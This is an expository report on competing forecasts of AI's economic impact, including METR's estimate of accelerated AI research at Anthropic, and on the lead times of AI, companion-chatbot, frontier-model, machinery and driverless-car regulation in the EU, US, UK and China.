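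Binder argues that if AGI might be decades away, a few years' delay from slow adoption hardly matters. That is reasonable when looking a century ahead, but a few years matter a great deal to a legislature deciding whether to act in 2028 or 2035. He also argues that growth wouldn't stop just because a few tasks still required humans. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, provided that people displaced from other jobs could learn the remaining ones.

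The forecast is weakest in its step from AI to physical work. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, but only if it works 168 hours a week and does the job as well as a person. At 40 hours a week it would take 25 weeks, still a very good investment if the robot works. He thinks hardware isn't the main obstacle because people already do skilled work with remotely operated machines. But in Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test, expert human operators failed about one time in five with unfamiliar robot arms, so intelligent control may not be enough for every chore.

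*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, considers nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, to forecasts that AI will cause explosive economic growth. They find most unlikely to be decisive, but conclude that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted. They put the odds of such growth by 2100 at about 50% if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

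### AI as an ordinary technology

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They call it "normal" because they expect people and institutions to determine how fast it spreads, as happened with other transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that useful products take longer to develop than better models. Developers can raise a test score in weeks, but they learn whether a product works by watching people use it, and they have to do that cautiously where mistakes cause injury. One of the paper's examples is a sepsis-prediction tool from the American health-records company Epic, which hospitals adopted widely before an outside study found that it missed about two-thirds of cases. After such failures, hospitals and regulators ask for more evidence,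 which takes time to collect.

Firms then have to reorganise. A bank that can draft loan decisions in seconds must still decide who checks them, who is responsible when one is wrong and what its loan officers should do instead. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of directing and supervising AI. They don't give a date for this or a numerical forecast for 2030, but their account implies that by then AI will be very common, professionals will still make most important decisions, and economic growth will be fairly ordinary.

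The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in November 2025, they agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI deployed in the near future would not be one. They mainly disagree about whether such a system could arrive soon and how much difference it would make.

The case for a slow spread is based on earlier technologies, when people had to do all the reorganising. AI agents could do some of it themselves, by moving data between old computer systems or training staff. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from firms that were slow to change. Neither would do much to shorten the wait at a hospital that needs three years of patient outcomes before it trusts a tool.

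### METR's estimate of AI progress at Anthropic

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the best evidence yet for the first step of the fast account. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

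Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, as its main measure. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused it.

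The result is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the redactions covered its analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take this finding, the most important one for the next few years, largely on trust.

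Even a doubling implies a very large effect on researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment. Suppose that growth in training compute and better algorithms each used to supply half of all progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve x times as fast to double the total, where

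0.5 + 0.5x = 2

so x = 3. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally for finding better algorithms, tripling the pace without extra computing power takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

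The same calculation shows why computing power could slow progress. If researchers become ten times as productive but capabilities improve only twice as fast, other limits are offsetting most of the productivity gain. According to METR, AI also can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although researchers saw signs that this might change soon.

For daily life, METR's result mostly suggests that better software will be available sooner. Understanding AI notes that benchmark tasks are usually self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of what people do at work. METR was also unsure how far its result applied to real-world abilities. The share of working-age Americans who use generative AI has grown by roughly ten percentage points a year since 2024, with no visible jump after October 2025. METR didn't measure robots' ability to handle objects, so its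 estimate isn't evidence that household robots will arrive earlier, unless faster software research also speeds up their development.

### Why economists expect ordinary growth

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of AI progress and its economic effects from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took an average of eight hours to complete. Only about 3% of the experts they contacted completed it, so the researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

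On average, economists gave moderate AI progress by the end of 2030 a 47.4% chance and rapid progress a 14.0% chance. In the moderate scenario, robots can wash dishes as quickly as people and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, robots can help in any home or factory in the world. The survey question, like LEAP's, was which scenario a panel of experts would consider the best match, so the percentages may have some of the ambiguity that spoiled LEAP's question.

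The table shows median forecasts for annual growth in American gross domestic product (GDP), averaged over five years.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
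| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The overall growth forecast of 2.5% is slightly above the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term. Economists based their caution on the usual range of past growth, slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses and possible infrastructure shortages. They also noted that earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to affect the whole economy.

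The figures for 2025–2029 are a poor test of the fast account. The scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030, so even very capable systems would have had little time to affect growth by 2029. The figures for 2045–2049 are a much better test. The median economist expects growth of only 3.5% in those years, almost 20 years after robots become able to work in any factory. At that rate, GDP would double about every 20 years, while Binder expects physical output to double every year or two in a fully automated economy.

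Binder doesn't convert his estimate into GDP, because prices would collapse if machines made nearly everything. That explains part of the gap but surely not most of it. Economists were also much less certain about rapid progress than their median suggests, with a range of 1% to 7% growth for the late 2040s. Some AI experts forecast growth above 10%.

Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. So METR's result, which came out nine months after the survey closed, might not change many economists' growth forecasts even if it convinced them that AI was improving faster.

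Economic models also leave the question open. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. An OECD study put the gain at 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries most exposed to AI. Binder objects that a Nobel laureate's widely cited forecast of small gains in effect assumes that AI will stay at its 2023 level for ten years. This is a strong criticism of any model that makes that assumption, but it doesn't apply to economists who expect AI to be capable but adopted slowly.

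### Electric motors and motor cars

The economic historian Paul David described the classic case of slow diffusion in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. The large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

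Factories had been built around a steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts carrying power to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. That often required a new factory, and owners didn't want to abandon old ones that still worked. Electricity also had to become cheaper, and engineers had to learn how to design the new plants.

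Many firms probably use AI the way those owners used their first large motor. In the Census Bureau survey described earlier, about 70% of firms whose workers used AI said it only helped with existing tasks.

Cars replaced horses for personal transport much faster. According to the Census Bureau's *Historical Statistics of the United States*, Americans had about 140,000 registered cars in 1907 and 10.7 million in 1922. The number doubled about every 2.4 years, and the country went from one car for every 620 people to one for every ten.

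How quickly cars replaced horses depended largely on price. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 at $850 and, helped by the moving assembly line from 1913, cut its price to around $300 by the end of 1922. A family could also replace its horse without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. The car made the same trips on the same roads and didn't need feeding when nobody used it. Safety requirements were light, and road deaths rose from several hundred a year to about 15,000. Farms still had nearly as many horses in 1922 as in 1907, because a car couldn't pull a plough and tractors were only beginning to spread.

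The contrast between these cases depends partly on the starting year. Carl Benz patented his motor car in 1886, so cars also took more than three decades to go from an early working product to mass use. Their spread looks fast when counted from 1907 because a cheap, reliable model went on sale soon afterwards.

AI software has passed that point for individuals, who can use a chatbot without anyone else having to change. Inside a firm, it is more like the electric motor, because other people have to change how they work. There is no household robot equivalent to the Model T yet, so a long wait followed by a rapid spread would fit the history of the car well. Even then, robots would have to meet much stricter safety standards than cars did in 1908.

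### Data centres, debt, cost and trust

On 3 November 2026, voters in the United States opposed data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B reported that month that opponents were worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

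Campaigners presumably put these measures on the ballot where they expected to win, so the results don't show what the whole country thinks. The votes are also more likely to move data centres than to stop them, since companies can build in other counties or abroad. But moving a project takes time, and new sites need power lines as well as permits. In Cotra's calculation, computing power contributes to progress both directly and through researchers' experiments, so a long shortage would slow the first step of the fast account. It would do much less to stop people from using existing models.

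Debt could cause a more sudden slowdown. In November, Reuters reported a Bank of England warning that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

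A market crash would probably slow construction more than everyday use. The Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults using the internet rose from 52% in 2000 to 61% in 2003. AI differs in that every chatbot answer costs its provider money, and only about one in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pays. If investors stopped covering the losses, companies might restrict free versions, and the people who use AI least would be the most likely to give it up. A crash would hurt robot makers more, because they need money for factories before they have many customers.

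Cost slows the spread of robots in homes more than the spread of chatbots. People can cancel a chatbot subscription after a month, but a $20,000 humanoid robot costs about as much as a car. Robot makers therefore need to either cut prices sharply or build a machine that reliably saves hours of work.

Distrust hasn't had much visible effect on the use of software. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, while chatbots became common. Distrust has more effect where people must risk their bodies, children or homes, or where officials can withdraw a permit. In 2025, about six in ten American drivers told the motoring organisation AAA that they were afraid to ride in a self-driving car. A single collision started the collapse of Cruise's service.

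### What to look for by the end of 2028

Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make planners reconsider long timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. By METR's measure, AI in May 2026 could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person about three hours. That length would have to double 4.7 more times to reach 80 hours, or two working weeks. If it doubled every six months, it would get there around September 2028.

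Those two signs would support the idea that AI is speeding up its own development, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both and still expect AI to spread slowly. The table therefore also includes measures of use and economic effects. The thresholds are rough judgements based on the trends described so far.

| Measure | Level in 2026 | Would favour the fast account by the end of 2028 | Would favour the slow account |
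| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pace of improvement in AI models | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic | Four times or more, at several companies | Twice or less |
| American work hours assisted by AI | 6.3% | Above 20% | About 10% |
| Firms whose AI only helps with existing tasks | About 70% of those whose workers use it | Below 40% | Above 60% |
| Robots doing chores in unfamiliar homes | 56% success on three chores | Above 90%, including kitchen work | Below 80%, or success only with remote operators |
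| Buyers of humanoids | Mostly research, entertainment and data collection | Mostly employers placing repeat orders | Little change |

If the share of work hours that involve AI keeps to its recent trend, it will reach 10% to 13% by the end of 2028, so a figure above 20% would be a clear break. The software measures could easily show fast progress while the robot measures show slow progress. That result would support *AI 2027*'s account of research, but its dates for a robot economy would be far too early.

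Employment data are harder to interpret. Karger and colleagues cite an American study that found a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline wasn't linked to whether their employers had adopted AI. A stronger test would be whether, by 2028, firms that use AI heavily hire fewer beginners than similar firms that don't.

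## How long does it take to make rules for AI and robots?

China's rules for AI companions became binding less than seven months after the government published a draft. The European Union's requirements for AI in machinery will take more than seven years. The first duties under American state laws on AI companions and the largest AI developers take 8 to 22 months to become binding.

The table shows the time from the first formal proposal to the day the rule becomes binding, rounded to the nearest month. The last column gives the closest available measure of how widespread the technology was. Some of the figures in that column come from another country or cover a broader category of products than the rule does.

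| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | Binding | Months | How widespread the technology was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act: banned practices | April 2021 | June 2024 | February 2025 | 45 | ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021; 45% of working-age Americans used generative AI in mid-2024 and 33% of people in the EU in 2025 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 79 | As above |
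| EU AI Act: AI in regulated products | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2028 | 87 | As above |
| California SB 243 (companions) | January 2025 | October 2025 | January 2026 | 11 | 13% of American teenagers used companions daily in 2025; 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support in February 2026 |
| China's measures on human-like AI | December 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 | 7 | No comparable count |
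| California SB 53 (frontier developers) | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and 900 million in February 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | 22 | 500 million in April 2025, 1.2 billion in November 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315: first duties | May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 | 8 | 1 billion in July 2026, 1.2 billion in November |
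| Illinois SB 315: audits | May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2028 | 20 | As above |
| EU Machinery Regulation | April 2021 | June 2023 | January 2027 | 69 | A few hundred humanoids made in 2022; nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026 |
| California driverless car rules | February 2012 | February 2018 | April 2018 | 73 | No driverless service open to the public at any of these dates |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | November 2023 | May 2024 | Planned for late 2027 | 44–50 | No public driverless service in 2023 or 2024 |
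| UN rules on autonomous weapons | November 2013 | Not adopted | None | More than 156 | No reliable count |

### The AI Act's many dates

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT came out. The Act bans a few practices, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and requires some others, such as chatbots, to be identified as AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, during the negotiations. If the law had passed more quickly, it probably would not have covered these models.

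The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal, but companies had no new duties that day. The duties begin in stages:

- **2 February 2025:** bans on practices such as social scoring.
- **2 August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- **2 August 2026:** most other rules, including the duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI.
- **2 December 2026:** a new ban on AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
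- **2 December 2027:** duties for high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan.
- **2 August 2028:** duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.
- **2 August 2030:** duties for older high-risk systems that public authorities use.

The two main sets of high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Postponing the rules took about eight months, a fifth of the time the original Act took to come into force.

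Late technical standards were a major reason for the delay. The Act sets broad requirements, such as that a high-risk system must be accurate and robust. Harmonised standards turn these requirements into tests that an engineer can carry out, and regulators presume that a company following the standards complies with the law. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

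The EU's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also attributes the delay to national governments' slow progress in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act. It calls on the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time, but the standards bodies' record gives little reason to be confident of that.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time, because the demands on high-risk systems were excessive from the start. "Cosmetic" is too strong, since the amendment also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved machinery into a separate regime. But she is right that extra time doesn't make a requirement easier to meet.

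### Rules for AI companions

California's SB 243 was introduced on 30 January 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), the text of the law, covers AI systems that respond like a person and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition depends on what a system can do, so it probably covers general-purpose chatbots as well as products sold as companions. The law excludes bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, most video game characters, and simple voice assistants.

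Companies must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They also need a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide and for directing users to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

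The word "knows" is a weakness, because a company that never checks ages may not know which of its users are children. The state will also have little routine data on how well the law works until July 2027, when companies must start reporting how often they refer users to crisis services. A follow-up bill analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee would strengthen protections for minors, including those against sexually explicit material.

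The deaths of teenagers made the problem hard for legislators to ignore. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used its chatbot heavily. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that SB 243 drew more attention after 16-year-old Adam Raine, who had talked with ChatGPT many times, died by suicide in April 2025. Padilla and his co-sponsor had already introduced the bill by then, but Raine's death may have helped it pass.

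China moved faster and required more. Its internet regulator's draft notice, dated 27 December 2025, gave the public until 25 January to comment. The regulator and four other government departments issued the final rules on 10 April, to take effect on 15 July (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*).

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that companies may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services. If an adult shows signs of dependence, the service must display a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the company must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

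Companies must assess the safety of a service before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Some duties therefore grow with adoption, without anyone having to forecast it. The largest fine is about $30,000, which wouldn't worry a big company, but regulators can also order the company to stop offering the service.

The Chinese rules exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. That could leave out a general-purpose chatbot even if many people confide in it. California's definition handles this case better, although its law imposes lighter duties.

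### Rules for frontier developers

Three American states have passed laws for developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. The law firm Davis Polk explains that California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties.

California's SB 53 took less than nine months to go from introduction to the governor's signature, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The law requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns.

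Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* traces the process back further, to February 2024, when the same senator, Scott Wiener, introduced SB 1047. The governor vetoed that stricter bill, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. Counting from SB 1047, the lead time was about 23 months instead of 12, and getting a law enacted also required accepting a weaker one.

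New York's RAISE Act began as an Assembly bill in March 2025 (BillTrack50, *NY A06453*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and she signed the final version in March 2026. The law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It doesn't protect whistleblowers.

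Illinois was even faster because it reused an old bill. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*, SB 315 started in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans. Legislators apparently added the AI text through amendments, the first of which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on 11 May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Senate passed the new version ten days later by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0.

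The Illinois law goes further than the other two by requiring independent audits every year. But the audits and the duty to have a safety framework begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm thinks the three laws are similar enough to act as a national standard. That standard may not last, because President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for measures, including possible lawsuits, against state AI laws his administration considers too burdensome.

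All three laws concern disasters. In New York, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from causes such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The laws do not cover a household robot that injures one child.

### Machines that share space with people

The Commission proposed the Machinery Regulation on the same day as the AI Act. Baker McKenzie (2025) says that most of it will apply from 20 January 2027, and that it is meant to address new risks from autonomous mobile machines and AI. Until then, manufacturers follow a directive from 2006.

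The Regulation requires a machine whose behaviour changes as it learns to stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. Its software must be able to record data about safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. Where people and machines share a space, designers must prevent dangerous contact and consider the psychological stress that working near the machine may cause. The machine should also communicate what it is about to do in a way people can understand.

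These are sensible requirements for a humanoid, but they are hard to test, because someone has to decide how much stress is acceptable and an engineer has to show that a robot foundation model will never leave its defined task. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety company, reports that industry asked to postpone some of the requirements because standards were late. Where there is no harmonised standard, Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of scientific knowledge. Large manufacturers can afford to do this, but small ones may find it difficult.

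The general safety rules for new machines will apply for about 18 months before the AI-specific ones do. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the 2026 amendment moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Standards for robots in homes already exist, but they are voluntary in most places. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took about eight years to write ISO 13482, its standard for personal care robots, which it published in 2014. It covers robots that do household tasks, help people move or carry people. Manufacturers that follow it have to identify hazards such as collisions, instability and battery fires, then reduce them through design, limits on speed and force, and protective stops. The standard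 predates robot foundation models, and a manufacturer can't list in advance the movements of a robot that runs on one.

Cutting the power makes an industrial arm safe, but it can make a walking humanoid fall on someone nearby. In 2025 an ISO group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively in industrial workplaces, where employers can train staff and mark out areas to avoid. Some factory limits on how hard a robot may touch a person come from pain tests on 100 healthy adults, which are a poor guide to how hard a robot may bump into a toddler.

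In 2026, China's industry ministry published a standards system for humanoids and other robots with AI. Han Kun, a Chinese law firm, says it responds to questions about physical safety and responsibility. A standards system is mainly a plan for which standards the country needs, so the detailed tests are still to come.

### Cars without drivers

California took six years to write rules for driverless cars. A 2012 state law required the Department of Motor Vehicles to write them by January 2015, but the rules for cars without a human driver took effect in April 2018. The rules require companies to have a remote link to the car, a recorder for crash data, insurance or other funds worth $5 million, and a plan for dealing with police and firefighters.

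Even so, the rules came more than two years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, and six years before it opened to everyone in San Francisco. The missed deadline did little harm because the cars arrived even later. Legislators passed a second law in 2024 in response to robotaxis that were already on the road. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and emergency officials have been able to order a fleet to keep out of an area.

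The United States has no single national system for approving driverless services. Federal regulators collect crash reports and oversee how vehicles are built, while states decide who may drive. A company can therefore face different rules when it crosses a state border. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a national framework, but the Senate didn't.

On the government's schedule, the United Kingdom will take about nine years to make its rules for self-driving cars. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, started its review in 2018. Parliament later passed the Automated Vehicles Act in about six months. The Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and makes a company, not the passenger, responsible for how the car drives. The government expected to need until the second half of 2027 to write the detailed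 rules, but planned to permit pilot taxi services from spring 2026.

A UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted rules for automated lane keeping in June 2020, and they came into force in January 2021. At first they covered only cars moving at up to 60 km/h, with a driver ready to take over, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, which avoided the hardest part of sharing space with people. The forum later set a target of June 2026 for a global regulation on fully automated driving, which would be seven years after it agreed a framework for the work.

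### What is left uncovered at home

The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment. Robot vacuum cleaners clearly count as household appliances, but it is less clear whether a humanoid that folds laundry does. If it does, general product safety law still applies, but the Regulation's requirements for learning machines may not. The Commission could settle this with guidance long before many households own a humanoid.

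In the United States, no federal agency has to approve a household robot before it goes on sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall if a product turns out to be dangerous. This approach works reasonably well for a toaster with a faulty wire, but less well for a robot whose behaviour changes with every software update, because a robot that injured someone in March may behave differently by the time an investigator tests it in June.

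Another gap in robot safety rules is that most standards address collisions but not who is watching through a remotely operated robot. European data protection law covers much of this, but protection in America varies by state. Safety rules also rarely specify how reliable a robot must be at its job, so a robot can meet every limit on force and speed and still leave a pan on a hot stove.

The rules cover small humanoid robots for children unevenly. A talking robot that forms a relationship with a child could count as a companion chatbot under SB 243, although legislators mainly had apps in mind. China's measures apply to any format, but they exclude educational services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Companies already sell these robots for both education and companionship, so some may try to use that exclusion.

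Compensation rules are easier to update than safety tests. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. People injured by faulty software will be able to claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. The Directive may encourage manufacturers to be careful, but it doesn't define what makes a household robot safe.

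### Why some rules take months and others take years

The quickest rules mostly require companies to do something they can do straight away, such as display a notice, publish a document or report an incident. The slowest rules require a machine to pass a technical test that nobody has written yet. SB 243 could take effect within a year partly because it requires companies to have a procedure for suicidal users but doesn't specify how well the procedure must work.

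The parts of the AI Act are useful to compare because the same legislators agreed to all of them. Bans on particular practices took effect 45 months after the proposal, while duties that depend on standards will take 79 to 87 months. The ban on sexual images was faster, becoming binding a little over a year after the Commission proposed the amendment that now contains it. The amendment describes the harm as severe and the tools as already widespread. It also gives companies some flexibility by allowing general image generators that have reasonable and adequate safeguards.

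Governments also save time by using powers they already have. China's regulator could issue its measures under existing laws, without a vote in the legislature. In June 2026 the American government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models without passing a new law. But moving quickly gives people who might spot mistakes less time to object. The Chinese public had 29 days to comment on the companion rules.

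A narrow subject makes rules quicker to write, but they can still take years. California's driverless car rules dealt with one kind of product and took 73 months, because regulators had to decide how a company could show that a car was safe without a driver. The AI Act is difficult because it covers software used in hiring, medical devices and lifts, and each industry has its own regulators, tests and objections.

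International agreement can be slower than any of these. Members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decided in November 2013 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without human control. They didn't agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

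The Convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and the countries with the most advanced weapons have the most to lose from restrictions. Even if the experts finish on time, the text will come 15 years after countries agreed to hold the talks. The UN's lane-keeping rules show that countries can agree on international rules faster. Carmakers wanted common rules so they could sell the same car in many countries, the subject was narrow, and governments could choose not to apply the result.

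### How much can a technology grow while legislators work?

As with robot production, a quantity that doubles every d months grows over a lead time of L months by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The AI Act took 39 months from proposal to coming into force. If a product's annual output doubled every nine months, it would grow about 20-fold in that time (2^(39/9)). At that rate, annual production of humanoid robots would rise from 16,000 in 2025 to about 320,000 after 39 months.

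| Lead time | Doubling every 9 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months (China's companion rules) | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months (SB 53) | 2.5 times | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 39 months (AI Act, to coming into force) | 20 times | 9.5 times | 3.1 times |
| 69 months (Machinery Regulation) | 203 times | 54 times | 7.3 times |
| 87 months (AI Act, regulated products) | 813 times | 152 times | 12 times |

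The largest numbers illustrate the risk of long lead times, but they aren't forecasts, because few products keep doubling every nine months for six or seven years. The formula also stops working as a technology nears the maximum number of people who could use it. About half of American adults already use chatbots, so that share can at most roughly double, however long a law takes. Robots and personal agents have much more room to grow.

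After steady growth of this kind, most machines are new. If output grows 20-fold while legislators work on a proposal, about 95% of all the machines made by the time they finish will have come out after the proposal. This matters because new rules often don't apply to older products. For example, a machine that reaches the EU market before 20 January 2027 only has to meet the old directive.

The AI Act allows companies more leeway. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant deadline, it can keep selling the same model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early, but the exemption may matter less for products that change often, because a major software update could end it.

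The calculation can also be run backwards. To have a rule in place when a technology reaches a share s, legislators need to propose it when the share is

s / 2^(L/d)

Suppose a government wants binding rules in place by the time robotaxis provide 10% of ride-hailing trips, and the robotaxi share doubles every year. If rules take 39 months to go from proposal to binding, the government would have to propose them when the share is about 1%, which is roughly the US share in 2026 on Dan Mayland's path. If they take 12 months, it could wait until the share is 5%.

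## Should rules be set now or wait for more evidence?

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, a government can change it easily but doesn't know enough about its effects to choose the right changes. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered how companies built cars and how people used them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution from cars.

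Collingridge proposed ways to ease the problem, which Genus and Stirling describe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. They include keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and building systems from many small units instead of a few huge ones. For example, a city can withdraw a robotaxi company's permit if it still has two other companies and a good bus service, but not if it has closed its bus routes and relies on that company alone.

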